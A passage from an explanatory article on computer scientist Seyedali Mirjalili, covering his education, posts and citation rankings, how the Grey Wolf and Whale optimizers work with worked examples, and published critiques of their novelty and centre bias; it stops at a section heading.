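# Seyedali Mirjalili: swarm optimization research and public commentary on AI

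## Education, academic posts and citation rankings

Seyedali Mirjalili, also known as Ali Mirjalili, is an Iranian-born computer scientist and a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia. He works on optimization and is best known for two algorithms, the Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO), which he published with two co-authors in 2014, and the Whale Optimization Algorithm (WOA), which he published with Andrew Lewis in 2016. Other researchers have cited the two papers many thousands of times, and Mirjalili is near the top of international citation rankings. He also writes and speaks about AI for the general public.

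### Optimization in plain terms

Solving an optimization problem means finding the choices that make some quantity, called the objective function, as small or as large as possible. For example, an engineer designing a footbridge from 20 steel bars might want the lightest bridge that will carry its load. The objective function is the total weight, and the choices are the thicknesses of the bars. If each bar comes in ten thicknesses, there are 10²⁰ possible bridges, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years to check them all.

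The slope of the objective function sometimes provides a shortcut by showing which way to search, but often this doesn't work. The numbers may come from a simulation that gives no slope, or the slope may lead to a design that is better than similar designs but still far from the best. Engineers then often use a metaheuristic, a general search procedure that looks for good solutions by trial and adjustment, without a guarantee of finding the best one.

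Mirjalili specializes in swarm intelligence, a branch of metaheuristics in which many simple candidate solutions move through the search space (the set of all possible designs) and influence one another. In the footbridge case, each candidate is a complete list of 20 thicknesses. The program scores every candidate, moves each one partway toward the better ones, adds some randomness, and repeats.

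The standard example is particle swarm optimization (PSO), which Kennedy and Eberhart introduced in 1995. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, give its usual update rule, which in words comes to this:

new velocity = ω × old velocity + φ₁ × *a* × (own best position − current position) + φ₂ × *b* × (neighbors' best position − current position)

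new position = current position + new velocity

Here ω sets how much of the previous movement carries over, φ₁ sets the pull toward the best position the candidate has found, φ₂ sets the pull toward the best position its neighbors have found, and *a* and *b* are random. The designer also decides which candidates count as neighbors. Information about a good position reaches the whole swarm at once if all candidates are neighbors, but spreads slowly if each candidate's only neighbors are the two adjacent to it.

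### Education

The staff page *Prof. Seyedali Mirjalili* from GLA University in India, where Mirjalili is an adjunct professor, gives the most exact dates for his degrees. He studied computer engineering at Yazd University in Iran from September 2003 to July 2008 and wrote his bachelor's thesis on a 3D simulation of an underwater glider. He then studied for a master's degree in computer science at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia from June 2009 to August 2011.

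In his master's thesis, Mirjalili combined PSO with gravitational search, a method that treats candidate solutions as masses that attract one another, with better candidates being heavier. He used the hybrid to train multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. Training a network means choosing its internal weights to reduce its errors on example data. This is an optimization problem like the footbridge, with weights replacing the bar thicknesses and error replacing the bridge's mass.

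Mirjalili then moved to Griffith University in Brisbane for a doctorate, which ran from April 2012 to 2 December 2016. His thesis was titled *Confidence-based Robust Multi-Objective Optimisation of Engineering Design Problems*. Torrens University's *Seyedali Mirjalili is recognised as the world's best AI expert* gives 2015 as the year he finished, but 2016 looks right, since the Torrens University research profile and a computer-science bibliography's entry, *Seyedali Mirjalili*, both give an award date in that year.

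"Multi-objective" means that the designer has several goals at once. Suppose the footbridge should be light and sag as little as possible. Lighter bridges tend to sag more, so no single design is best. The answer is a set of designs, each of which can be improved on one goal only by doing worse on the other.

Mirjalili, Lewis and Dong (2018), in *Confidence-based robust optimisation using multi-objective meta-heuristics*, define robust optimization as the search for optimal solutions that are least sensitive to disturbances, or departures from the plan. For example, no factory cuts steel exactly to size, so the lightest bridge design on paper is a bad one if the bridge fails when one bar is a millimeter too thin. The problem is harder with several objectives because a design's performance has to stay stable on all of them.

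The "confidence" in the thesis title refers to a way of saving computation. A program can reliably test a design's robustness by evaluating many slightly altered copies of it, but this takes a lot of computation. Reusing nearby designs that the search has already evaluated takes much less, but the results are unreliable. In *Confidence measure*, Mirjalili, Lewis and Mostaghim (2015) proposed a metric meant to make this second method more reliable.

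Mirjalili's doctoral thesis was not about the algorithms he is best known for. The Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO) paper appeared two years into his doctorate and the Whale Optimization Algorithm (WOA) paper in its final year. In 2015 and 2016 he also published, as sole author, the Ant Lion Optimizer, the Moth-Flame Optimization Algorithm, the Dragonfly Algorithm and the Sine Cosine Algorithm.

### Academic posts

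On the personal website *Seyedali Mirjalili*, he gives the following posts:

| Institution | Post | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National University of Singapore | Visiting researcher | 2018 |
| Griffith University, Australia | Adjunct principal research fellow | 2018–2023 |
| Torrens University Australia | Professor | 2019–present |
| Yonsei University, South Korea | Distinguished researcher | 2020–2022 |
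| Óbuda University, Hungary | Distinguished professor | 2022–present |
| VSB – Technical University of Ostrava, Czech Republic | Distinguished professor | 2024–present |
| De La Salle University, Philippines | Distinguished visiting professor | 2024–present |

Mirjalili's main appointment is at Torrens; adjunct, visiting and distinguished positions are usually part-time or honorary. His Griffith post was at the Institute for Integrated and Intelligent Systems, according to his author biography on the book service Everand.

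The website lists no academic post for 2017, the year after Mirjalili's doctorate, but the publication list at GLA University has 16 journal articles for that year and 19 for 2018. These include joint work with Lewis, who had been a co-author throughout Mirjalili's years at Griffith.

Mirjalili founded the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and Optimisation (AIRO) at Torrens University in 2019, when he was an associate professor. The university introduced him as the centre's director that year in *Seyedali (Ali) Mirjalili declared one of world's most influential researchers*. It still called him the director when it publicized his place in a 2023 newspaper ranking.

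He no longer runs the centre. Torrens University's *Tony Jan*, a profile that mentions events of 2026, lists Jan as the current director. Jan was already director when the university announced, in *Researchers recognised among top 2% in AI and Biomedical Engineering*, that two colleagues had made the 2023 "Stanford" ranking. Mirjalili is now a research professor at AIRO, according to the university's *Ali Mirjalili*. His own website still has "Director" under his name, without specifying of what.

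Both the website and the university cite work on Amica, an online service for separating couples, as an example of his commitment to responsible AI. His Torrens University research profile lists two Amica projects. The first, "Analysis and improvement of machine learning models in Amica", was contract research that ran from 8 August to 4 November 2022. Mirjalili led it, with K. R. Vaghjiani as second investigator and T. Miller as partner investigator. The second, "Analysis and Optimisation of Amica's Machine Learning Model", was funded by a competitive grant and lasted under three weeks in July 2023, with Mirjalili as the only named investigator. Going by the titles, he was examining and tuning the service's existing models. The profile gives no results for either project.

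### The Highly Cited Researchers list

Mirjalili's biographies rely on two rankings that work quite differently. The first is the Highly Cited Researchers list, which the data company Clarivate publishes every November.

To make Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers, a researcher needs several papers that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year of publication. The 2025 list covered papers from 2014 to 2024, according to Adelaide University's *University top five in nation for research* (2025). Clarivate also screens candidates for excessive self-citation, extreme output and other odd patterns of publishing and citation. The 2026 list has 6,802 people but 7,090 entries, because some people appear in more than one field, and 292 of the entries belong to Australia, according to 王 and 宛 (2026), in *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单*.

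The Torrens University profile puts Mirjalili "on the list of the top 1% of highly-cited researchers since 2019". The wording is loose, because the 1% threshold applies to papers, not people. The university announced the 2019 listing at the time. The publisher of the journal *Algorithms*, on whose editorial board Mirjalili sat, announced the next two in *Dr. Seyedali Mirjalili Recognized as 2020 Highly Cited Researcher (Clarivate)* (2020) and *Dr. Seyedali Mirjalili Receives "2021 Highly Cited Researcher" Distinction* (2021). From 2022 on, the claim rests on the general phrase "since 2019" in the biographies.

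### The "Stanford" list

The claim that Mirjalili has been the "No. 1 AI researcher" since 2023 comes from the second ranking, which universities tend to call Stanford's list of the world's top scientists. The ranking is a database that John Ioannidis, a professor at Stanford, publishes with Elsevier, which owns the citation index Scopus. Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas (2020) described an early update in *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators*, and a new version has come out roughly every year.

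Ioannidis ranks people by a composite score, the c-score. Explore Labs' *Stanford top 2% scientists list 2026 and earlier*, a search tool for the database, sets out its six ingredients:

- total citations
- the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of an author's papers have at least *h* citations each
- the hm-index, a version of the h-index that divides credit among co-authors
- citations to papers in three kinds of authorship position: single, first and last author

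Someone who is mostly a middle author on large teams therefore scores lower than someone with the same number of citations to papers they led. This probably helps Mirjalili. The publication database behind Scinapse's *Seyedali Mirjalili* lists him as lead author of 170 of his 523 publications, and those 170 have about 61% of the citations.

Each version has a career-long list, which counts all citations since 1996, and a single-year list, which counts only those received in the latest calendar year and so favors people whose work is currently popular. The newest version, *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (Ioannidis, 2026), was released on 7 October 2026 and covers citations to the end of 2025. It sorts scientists into 174 subfields and includes the top 100,000 by c-score, plus anyone in the top 2% of their subfield.

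The "No. 1" claim goes back to version 6, from October 2023, which NOVA University Lisbon says used data up to the end of 2022. Torrens University reported at the time that Mirjalili ranked first in artificial intelligence and fifth across all fields on the single-year list, and 17th on the career-long list. His ranking had been rising for a while. A biography at the University of Jordan, where he belongs to a research group, lists him as fourth in the subfield "Artificial Intelligence & Image Processing" in 2020, and 21st across all disciplines.

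According to the university, Mirjalili had the highest citation score in one subfield for citations received in 2022. This is a real distinction, but a much narrower one than "No. 1 AI researcher", and sixteen people were ahead of him on the career-long list in the same edition. The basis for "since 2023" is less clear. In *Recognition of Our Group Members in Stanford University's Top 2% Scientists List*, the University of Jordan confirms that he was on the list every year from 2020 to 2025, but the list includes everyone in the top 2%, and the announcement doesn't give his rank. The only sources for his first place in the editions after 2023 are his own and his employer's biographies.

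Ioannidis cautions against this kind of use, warning that some websites present the data misleadingly, for instance "as absolute evidence of excellence".

### Citation totals and what they measure

The Torrens University research profile lists the highest current figures, with more than 800 publications, more than 160,000 citations and an h-index of 150. Other counts differ, partly because they date from different years. One earlier count is in an author biography at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public.

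| Source | Approximate date | Publications | Citations | h-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torrens University, announcement | 2019 | 160+ | 12,000+ | not given |
| University of Jordan | 2021–2022 | 300+ | 40,000+ | 70 |
| The Conversation | 2023 or later | 500+ | 80,000+ | 90 |
| Scinapse | April 2025 | 523 | 91,100 | 102 |
| Mirjalili, website | 2026 | 700+ | 150,000+ | 150 |
| Torrens University, staff page | 2026 | 800+ | 150,000 | 140 |
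| Torrens University, research profile | 2026 | 800+ | 160,000+ | 150 |

Even the university's two current pages give h-indexes ten points apart. A year or so of growth wouldn't easily explain the gap between Scinapse and the biographies. The likely reason is that some databases count citations from theses, preprints and conference papers that others leave out, but the biographies don't name the database they used. Whichever count is right, Mirjalili has published at a very high rate, going from 160 publications in 2019 to 800 in 2026, or about 90 a year.

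On 6 June 2022, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues found 8,468 Google Scholar citations for the grey wolf optimizer (GWO) paper and 5,407 for the whale optimization algorithm (WOA) paper. Together, these 13,875 citations are about a third of the 40,000 total in the University of Jordan biography. The share may have been nearer a quarter, because the total was growing fast, with more than 21,000 citations in 2022 alone according to Torrens University. The moth-flame and ant lion papers had another 4,472 between them. The 2022 count for GWO and WOA is 9% of today's 160,000, but their current share must be higher because both papers will have gained citations since.

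An h-index of 150 requires 150 papers with at least 150 citations each, so Mirjalili has many well-cited papers besides these two famous ones. Each of the two counts only once toward the index, however many citations it has, so removing both would lower the index by two at most.

A citation shows that another author referred to a paper, but not why. Some of those who cite GWO used it to solve a problem; Torrens University mentions renewable energy, air quality warnings and breast cancer detection. Others modify the algorithm or compare their own new algorithms with it. Mirjalili has written a number of these follow-ups himself. The list at GLA University, which stops in 2020, has 22 further articles with the grey wolf or whale method in the title. That is far too few to account for thousands of citations, though self-citation across 800 publications could add up to more. For this reason,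 Ioannidis publishes every score with and without self-citations.

Citation indexes count criticism the same as praise, so Camacho-Villalón and colleagues add to both papers' totals by citing them to argue that neither contains a new idea. Citation counts also depend on a field's size and habits. A general-purpose method with free code, which people in dozens of engineering fields can apply to their own problems and write up, will collect citations faster than a theorem that few can use, whether or not it works better than older competing methods.

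## How the Grey Wolf and Whale optimizers work

The Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO) moves every candidate solution to a random point around the three best ones, and the randomness shrinks as the search goes on. Seyedali Mirjalili, Seyed Mohammad Mirjalili and Lewis (2014), in *Grey Wolf Optimizer*, took the idea from wolf packs in which a few dominant animals lead the hunt. They call the best candidate alpha, the next two beta and delta, and all the others omega. The "prey" is the best possible solution, whose position nobody knows.

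### GWO step by step

A run of GWO goes like this:

1. The program places a set of candidates at random in the search space.
2. It scores each candidate with the objective function.
3. It saves the three best positions found so far as the leaders.
4. It moves every candidate to a new position worked out from the leaders.
5. It goes back to step 2, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. The alpha is the answer.

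The fourth step is the one that sets GWO apart. In the notation of Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, each leader xₖ gives a candidate at x a target sₖ:

sₖ = xₖ − φ(2r − 1) × |2q × xₖ − x|

new position = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

The program draws r and q at random between 0 and 1, and lowers φ steadily from 2 to 0 over the run. For the footbridge, it applies the formula once per bar, drawing new values of r and q for each bar and each leader.

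The part between the vertical bars is a distance from the candidate to the leader. If q is 0.5, it is the true distance. Otherwise, it is usually too long or too short, because the formula first multiplies the leader's position by a random factor between 0 and 2. Mirjalili and colleagues compare the effect of this factor to obstacles in a wolf's path. They keep the factor's full range until the end of the run to help candidates that are stuck near a poor solution.

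The factor φ(2r − 1), which the original papers call A, sets how far from the leader the target lies and on which side. It is a random number between −φ and φ. (The text of the GWO paper has a range twice as wide, but this doesn't match the paper's own equation.)

Averaging the targets gives the three leaders equal weight, even if the alpha is far better than the other two. The algorithm uses scores only to choose the leaders, so a candidate moves to its new position even if that position scores worse.

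### A worked example

Suppose there is only one number to choose. The leaders are at 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate is at 6. Let φ = 1, and let r = 0.75 and q = 0.9 for all three leaders. Then A = 1 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.5, and 2q = 1.8.

| Leader | Distance | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 − 1.8 × 1 = 4.2 | 1 − 0.5 × 4.2 = −1.1 |
| 2 | 6 − 1.8 × 2 = 2.4 | 2 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 6 − 1.8 × 3 = 0.6 | 3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 |

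The mean of the targets is 0.8, so the candidate moves from 6 to 0.8, past all three leaders. If r were 0.25, A would be −0.5, the targets would be 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and the candidate would stop at 3.2, just short of the leaders.

φ limits how far the new position can be from the leaders' mean. With the leaders and q from the same example, the mean is 2 and the distance is at most 2.4 × φ.

| φ | Point in the run | Possible new positions |
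| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | start | −2.8 to 6.8 |
| 1 | halfway | −0.4 to 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 95% done | 1.76 to 2.24 |
| 0 | end | 2 |

Early in the run, a candidate can land well outside the region between the leaders, but near the end it can only make small adjustments. Researchers call the wide search exploration and the narrow search exploitation. Without enough exploration, the swarm settles on the first decent design it finds. It also needs enough exploitation to refine a good design.

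Mirjalili and colleagues count a move as exploration when the absolute value of A is above 1, and write that half of the rounds go to exploration and half to exploitation. This overstates the exploration. The absolute value of A can exceed 1 only in the first half of the run, while φ is above 1, and the chance that it does is 1 − 1/φ. That chance falls from 50% at the start to zero at the halfway point, and averages 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, over the first half.

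### WOA's three rules

Mirjalili and Lewis (2016), in *The Whale Optimization Algorithm*, based their method on humpback whales, which dive below a school of fish or krill and then swim up in a spiral, releasing bubbles that trap the prey. WOA has the same overall loop as GWO but saves only one leader, the best position found so far. It has three rules for moving a candidate.

The first moves it relative to the best position:

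new position = best − A × |2q × best − current|

This is GWO's target formula with a single leader. With the numbers from the worked example and the best position at 1, the candidate would move from 6 to −1.1.

Another rule has the same form, but with a randomly chosen member of the swarm in place of the best:

new position = random member − A × |2q × random member − current|

This lets candidates search areas away from the current best. The last rule puts the candidate on a logarithmic spiral around the best position:

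new position = best + |best − current| × e^(bl) × cos(2πl)

Here b is a constant that sets the shape of the spiral, and l is a random number between −1 and 1. The exponential scales the candidate's distance from the best position, and the cosine moves it from one side of that position to the other. For example, with b = 1, the best position at 1 and the candidate at 6, an l of −1 moves the candidate in to about 2.8. An l of −0.5 moves it past the best position to −2.0, and an l of 1 moves it out to 14.6.

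To choose a rule, the program draws a random number p between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5 or more, it uses the spiral. If p is below 0.5, it uses the best position when the magnitude of A is less than 1, and a random member otherwise. The original pseudocode follows this order, but the restatement by Camacho-Villalón and colleagues puts the check for a random member first.

The order shows how often each rule applies. Half of all moves are spirals. Since A reaches 1 in about 31% of draws in the first half of the run and in none after that, about 42% of all moves are relative to the best position and 8% to a random member. Mirjalili and Lewis credit WOA's results partly to separate phases of exploration and exploitation, each taking up almost half of the rounds. But they define exploration as following a random member, which happens much less often than that in their pseudocode.

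### Why the authors wanted new algorithms

Mirjalili and colleagues begin the GWO paper with four advantages of metaheuristics: they are simple, they fit many kinds of problem, they don't need the slope of the objective function, and they are good at avoiding solutions that are only locally best. These are reasons to use any metaheuristic, including PSO. The authors give two reasons for making a new one. They take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that no method is best for every problem, and to their knowledge, no swarm method had imitated the leadership hierarchy of grey wolves.

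That second claim was narrow. Mirjalili and Lewis's 2016 list of earlier swarm methods includes a "wolf pack search algorithm" from 2007 that is missing from the 2014 list. They justified WOA in a similar way, saying they knew of no earlier optimization work on the hunting behavior of humpbacks. They said WOA differs from GWO mainly in the spiral and in the choice between the best member and a random one. Neither paper starts from a type of problem that existing methods handle badly.

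### Tests on mathematical functions

Both papers use the same 29 test functions. Each is a formula with a known lowest value, so researchers can see how close a method gets to it. Seven have a single dip. Another 16 have many dips where a search can get stuck, and ten of those have a fixed, small number of variables. The last six, from a 2005 competition, are composites of shifted, rotated and stretched versions of simpler functions.

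Mirjalili and his co-authors compared GWO and WOA with PSO, gravitational search (GSA), differential evolution (DE), which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones, and fast evolutionary programming (FEP). On the composite functions, they replaced FEP with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. They ran GWO and WOA 30 times on each function and reported averages. For WOA, they used 30 candidates and 500 rounds, and copied most of the other algorithms' results from the GWO paper.

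The WOA comparison did not include GWO, but both algorithms were tested on some of the same functions, so their results can be compared. The table lists some of the averages. Lower is better, and the lowest possible value in every row is 0.

| Function | GWO | WOA | PSO | GSA | DE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 (one dip) | 6.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00014 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
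| F6 (one dip) | 0.82 | 3.12 | 0.00010 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 |
| F10 (many dips) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.40 | 0.28 | 0.062 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| F13 (many dips) | 0.65 | 1.89 | 0.0067 | 8.90 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| F27 (composite) | 123.1 | 53.8 | 314.3 | 170.0 | 324.9 |
| F29 (composite) | 43.1 | 57.9 | 861.4 | 142.1 | 490.9 |

Mirjalili and his co-authors call both algorithms "very competitive", which is fair for these results, but neither is a clear winner. On the 13 functions with 30 variables, GWO had the best average on four, and differential evolution (DE) was best or tied for best on seven. WOA also had the best average on four of the 13. GWO and WOA each had the best average on three of the six composite functions.

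F1 is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the exact centre of the search space. F6 is the same bowl with its lowest point moved to −0.5 on every axis, if the square brackets in its formula are ordinary ones. PSO and GSA did about equally well on both, but GWO and WOA were nearly perfect on F1 and worse than every rival on F6. A centre bias, a built-in pull toward the centre of the search space, would produce this pattern.

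The tables also have errors. GWO's standard deviation is negative for seven functions, which is impossible, so the GWO paper doesn't reliably show how much results varied between runs. The composite functions have 10 variables in the GWO paper and 30 in the WOA paper, yet the rival algorithms' results are identical in both. If WOA ran on 30 variables, it wasn't compared with its rivals on the same problems.

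### Engineering design problems

Mirjalili and colleagues then tried GWO on three standard design problems: minimizing the weight of a coil spring, the cost of a welded beam and the cost of a pressure vessel. Mirjalili and Lewis tried WOA on the same three problems and on three trusses, which are frameworks of bars much like the footbridge. All six problems have constraints, such as a limit on stress. The programs gave a very bad score to any design that broke a constraint, so that it wouldn't become a leader.

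| Problem | GWO | WOA | Best valid rival in either paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring (weight) | 0.012666 | 0.012676 | 0.012670 |
| Welded beam (cost) | 1.7262 | 1.7305 | 1.7247 |
| Pressure vessel (cost) | 6,051.56 | 6,059.74 | 6,059.73 |
| 15-bar truss (kg) | not tested | 105.735 | 105.735 |
| 25-bar truss (lb) | not tested | 544.61 | 544.99 |
| 52-bar truss (kg) | not tested | 1,902.605 | 1,902.605 |

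GWO's spring is only 0.03% lighter than the best competing design. Its pressure vessel is only about 0.1% cheaper, and the whole saving comes from the head thickness, which is 0.4345 in GWO's design and 0.4375 in most of the others.

Mirjalili and colleagues reported that GWO found the cheapest welded beam, but they left out an improved version of harmony search, another metaheuristic, from 2007. That method had found a slightly cheaper beam, at 1.7248, and Mirjalili and Lewis included it in a paper two years after the GWO paper. They wrote there that only two methods beat WOA on the spring, but their own table shows that PSO did too.

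WOA did better on the trusses, finding the lightest 25-bar design and tying for the lightest on the other two. For the 52-bar truss, it needed 2,250 evaluations of the objective function, while the two methods that found equally light designs needed 2,350 and 5,450. Fewer evaluations save time in engineering, where each one can require a long simulation.

### An application: slowing down light

The GWO paper also applies the algorithm to the design of an optical buffer, which slows light down so that an optical processor can adjust the timing of its signals. The buffer is a silicon slab with a lattice of holes and a patterned slot through the middle. GWO set eight values: five hole sizes and three slot dimensions.

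The objective function was the normalized delay-bandwidth product, which rises with both how much the device slows light and the range of wavelengths it can handle. Mirjalili and colleagues ran GWO 20 times on 24 processors of a cluster at Griffith University and kept the best design. Its delay-bandwidth product was 65% higher than that of an earlier design by Wu and colleagues (0.43 versus 0.26), and its wavelength range was 93% wider (33.9 versus 17.6 nanometers). It slowed light a little less, by a factor of 19.6 relative to empty space, compared with 23 for the earlier design.

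These figures were calculated for a design on paper. The result is good evidence that GWO can do useful engineering work, but it can't show whether PSO would have found the same design, because no other optimizer was run on the problem.

### Mirjalili's other algorithms

Mirjalili has published many more methods of this kind. Besides GWO and WOA, the main ones are:

- Moth-flame optimization (2015), which Mirjalili based on moths circling artificial lights, according to *Moth-flame optimization algorithm*, moves candidates in spirals toward good positions that members of the swarm have found, and uses fewer of these targets as time goes on.
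- The ant lion optimizer (2015) sends candidates on random walks inside regions around good solutions, and shrinks the regions over time, as Lones (2020), in *Mitigating Metaphors*, explains.
- The sine cosine algorithm (2016) has no animal in it, and makes candidates swing toward or away from the best solution by amounts that depend on sines and cosines, as described in MathWorks' *Sine Cosine Algorithm Toolbox*.
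- The salp swarm algorithm (2017), which he developed with colleagues, arranges candidates in a chain, like the chains that the jellyfish-like animals called salps form in deep oceans.

### Why so many people use them

One reason is that users have little to set up. A PSO user must choose values for ω and the two pulls, and the best values differ between problems. GWO's φ simply falls from 2 to 0. Mirjalili and Lewis tried starting values of 1, 2 and 4 for WOA on the 52-bar truss, and 2 worked best. MEALPY, a Python library of metaheuristics, lists only two parameters each for GWO, WOA and the moth-flame, ant lion and salp swarm methods. These are the number of candidates and the number of rounds, which any swarm method needs.

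The code is also short, since the core of GWO is one formula and an average. Unlike standard PSO, GWO and WOA don't keep a velocity or a personal best for each candidate. Lones says these simpler rules may make a method's behavior easier to understand, but may also confine the search to the space between existing candidates, so that it settles too early.

Anyone can download the programs for free. In *Whale Optimization Algorithm*, Mirjalili offers WOA in many programming languages, along with a toolbox for people who want to code as little as possible. Engineers who use MATLAB, a widely used package for technical computing, can get *A new MATLAB optimization toolbox*, which contains seven of his algorithms, from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB. According to MathWorks, users have downloaded his 55 files 180,589 times, including 11,005 downloads of the main WOA program.

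Many of the citations to new nature-inspired methods come from researchers in applied fields. Lones also thinks the less experienced among them wrongly assume that newer methods are better, so they pick the latest one instead of the most suitable. Free code also makes it easy to build new algorithms. The download page for Mirjalili's *Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO)* lists ten other programs on the site as inspired by it. Three are his own, and the rest include an octopus optimizer and a Chinese pangolin optimizer.

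## The dispute over whether the algorithms are new and effective

Critics of the Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO) and the Whale Optimization Algorithm (WOA) argue that the algorithms are particle swarm optimization (PSO) described with animal metaphors, and that they did well in their original tests because those tests happened to suit them. Either criticism could be true without the other, since an algorithm can perform well without being new.

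### Is GWO a version of PSO?

Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2020) argued that three animal-themed methods, GWO and the firefly and bat algorithms, repeat ideas from PSO. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues extended the argument to WOA and the moth-flame and ant lion algorithms in a longer 2022 paper. They rewrote each method in standard notation, split it into components, and looked for each component in older work.

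A revised version of PSO from 2011 uses the same information as the standard rule, a candidate's own best position and its neighbors' best, but in another way. For a candidate at x, it works out two points, P and L, and averages them with x:

P = x + φ₁ × *a* × (own best − x)

L = x + φ₂ × *b* × (neighbors' best − x)

c = (x + P + L) / 3

Here *a* and *b* are random, as in standard PSO. The program then picks a random point in the sphere centered at *c* with *x* on its surface, adds *ω* times the old velocity, and moves the candidate there.

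GWO also averages three points, namely the targets it calculates from the three leaders. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues see this as the same idea and conclude that GWO is a variant of the 2011 method. The formulas still differ in several ways:

| | PSO (2011 version) | GWO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guides | each candidate's own best and its neighbors' best | the same three leaders for everyone |
| New position | a random point around the average, plus some old velocity | the average itself |
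| Memory | velocity and personal best | neither |
| What the random factor multiplies | the difference between two positions | the leader's position, before the subtraction |
| Extra random factor | none | one that shrinks over the run |

The critics acknowledge most of these differences and find precedents for some. In 2008, Peña described simplified particle swarms that often have no velocity and can move a candidate to a weighted average of two points. GWO's averaging step applies the same rule to three points with equal weights. In 2004, PSO researchers had also tried coefficients that change during a run.

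GWO can fairly be called a variant of PSO, but the two are not identical. No choice of settings turns the 2011 rule into GWO. GWO also multiplies a position by a random number before subtracting, a step that greatly affects its performance and is absent from both PSO rules that the critics match to it.

### Where WOA's rules come from

Two of WOA's three rules are GWO's target formula with a single leader, so the same comparison applies. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues trace the spiral rule to extrapolation PSO, a variant from 2007. With one term removed and one constant set to 1, its rule is:

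new position = best + e^(*s*) × (best − x)

In extrapolation PSO, the exponent *s* depends on the gap between the candidate's score and the best score. WOA uses a random exponent instead, which the critics call the only difference, but WOA also multiplies by a cosine. As a result, WOA can place the candidate on either side of the best position, while extrapolation PSO always sends it past that position to the far side.

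The critics make a stronger case that WOA reuses Mirjalili's own earlier work. Its spiral equation is the one he used for moth-flame optimization a year before, and they object that the WOA paper doesn't mention this. They describe WOA as a combination of GWO and moth-flame optimization.

The critics classify the moth-flame algorithm as extrapolation PSO with a different way of assigning targets, though they know of no PSO variant that assigns them exactly that way. They match the ant lion optimizer to an evolution strategy from about 35 years earlier. They point out that its long random walks have almost the same effect as drawing one number from a bell curve.

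### Do the animals explain the design?

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also concluded that none of the six methods' metaphors brought useful ideas about solving optimization problems, or ideas that were new at the time.

The GWO paper describes seven steps in a wolf hunt, but the algorithm models only two, encircling and attacking. Mirjalili and his co-authors then added a search for other prey, which isn't one of the seven. As the critics read the paper, the first version of the formula tended to get stuck at poor solutions, so the authors added a second random factor. If so, an important part of the design came from repairing the wolf model. In WOA, only the spiral comes from whale behavior, and the "encircling" step is the same as in GWO.

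An obvious objection is that PSO also relies on a metaphor, flocks of birds. The critics accept this, but they defend PSO, evolutionary algorithms, simulated annealing and ant colony optimization (which Dorigo, one of the three, introduced), arguing that those metaphors led to new methods. Their suggestion that the newer metaphors are meant to conceal a lack of novelty is less well supported, because similarities between formulas don't show what an author intended.

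### Centre bias

The criticism of the algorithms' performance concerns centre bias. A good general-purpose method should behave the same wherever zero is. If every position in a problem shifts by 10, the candidates should make the same moves, 10 further along.

GWO doesn't do this. In the earlier worked example, the leaders were at 1, 2 and 3, and the candidate moved from 6 to 0.8. Now add 10 to every position and keep the random numbers the same, so that A is still 0.5 and 2q is still 1.8:

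| Leader | Distance | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 1.8 × 11 − 16 = 3.8 | 11 − 0.5 × 3.8 = 9.1 |
| 12 | 1.8 × 12 − 16 = 5.6 | 12 − 0.5 × 5.6 = 9.2 |
| 13 | 1.8 × 13 − 16 = 7.4 | 13 − 0.5 × 7.4 = 9.3 |

The candidate lands on 9.2, but a method unaffected by location would have put it on 10.8. The candidate is now 2.8 from the leaders' mean, compared with 1.2 in the original example.

The cause is the random factor that multiplies the leader's position. If the whole swarm has gathered at one point x, the true distance from any candidate to any leader is zero, but the formula gives |2q − 1| × |x|, which averages half of |x|. The average calculated distance is therefore 5 at x = 10 but only 0.0005 at x = 0.001. Steps shrink as the swarm nears zero and vanish there. A swarm that comes close to zero tends to stay there and can refine its answer to dozens of decimal places, even if nothing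 in the objective function keeps it there. Elsewhere, it can reach that precision only once φ has fallen.

This explains why GWO did much better on the centred bowl (F1) than on the shifted one (F6) in its original tests. The defect comes from the feature that most clearly separates GWO from PSO. PSO's pulls depend only on differences between positions, so shifting the problem doesn't affect them.

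Liu, Niu and colleagues (2019) identified a defect in the Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO) in *The defect of the Grey Wolf optimization algorithm and its verification method*. According to Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Salp Swarm Optimization*, the 2019 paper showed that GWO performs worse the farther the best solution lies from zero. *Benchmarking Meta-heuristic Optimization* (2020) reached a similar conclusion after GWO converged suspiciously fast.

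Castelli and colleagues found a related fault in Mirjalili's salp swarm algorithm. The leader's step includes the lower limit of the search range, so moving the range changes the step. When they shifted a simple two-variable, bowl-shaped test function away from zero, the algorithm did worse than random search. They also found that the salp paper calculates acceleration by dividing one velocity by another, and that the published program doesn't match the published formulas. Their corrected version still didn't beat simple, well-known metaheuristics, and they advised researchers to abandon the algorithm.

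According to *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020), many versions of older methods, namely PSO, genetic algorithms and differential evolution, have also exploited test functions whose solution lies at the center of the search space. The usual remedy is to shift the functions so that the solution is no longer at the center.

### Kůdela's test of 90 methods

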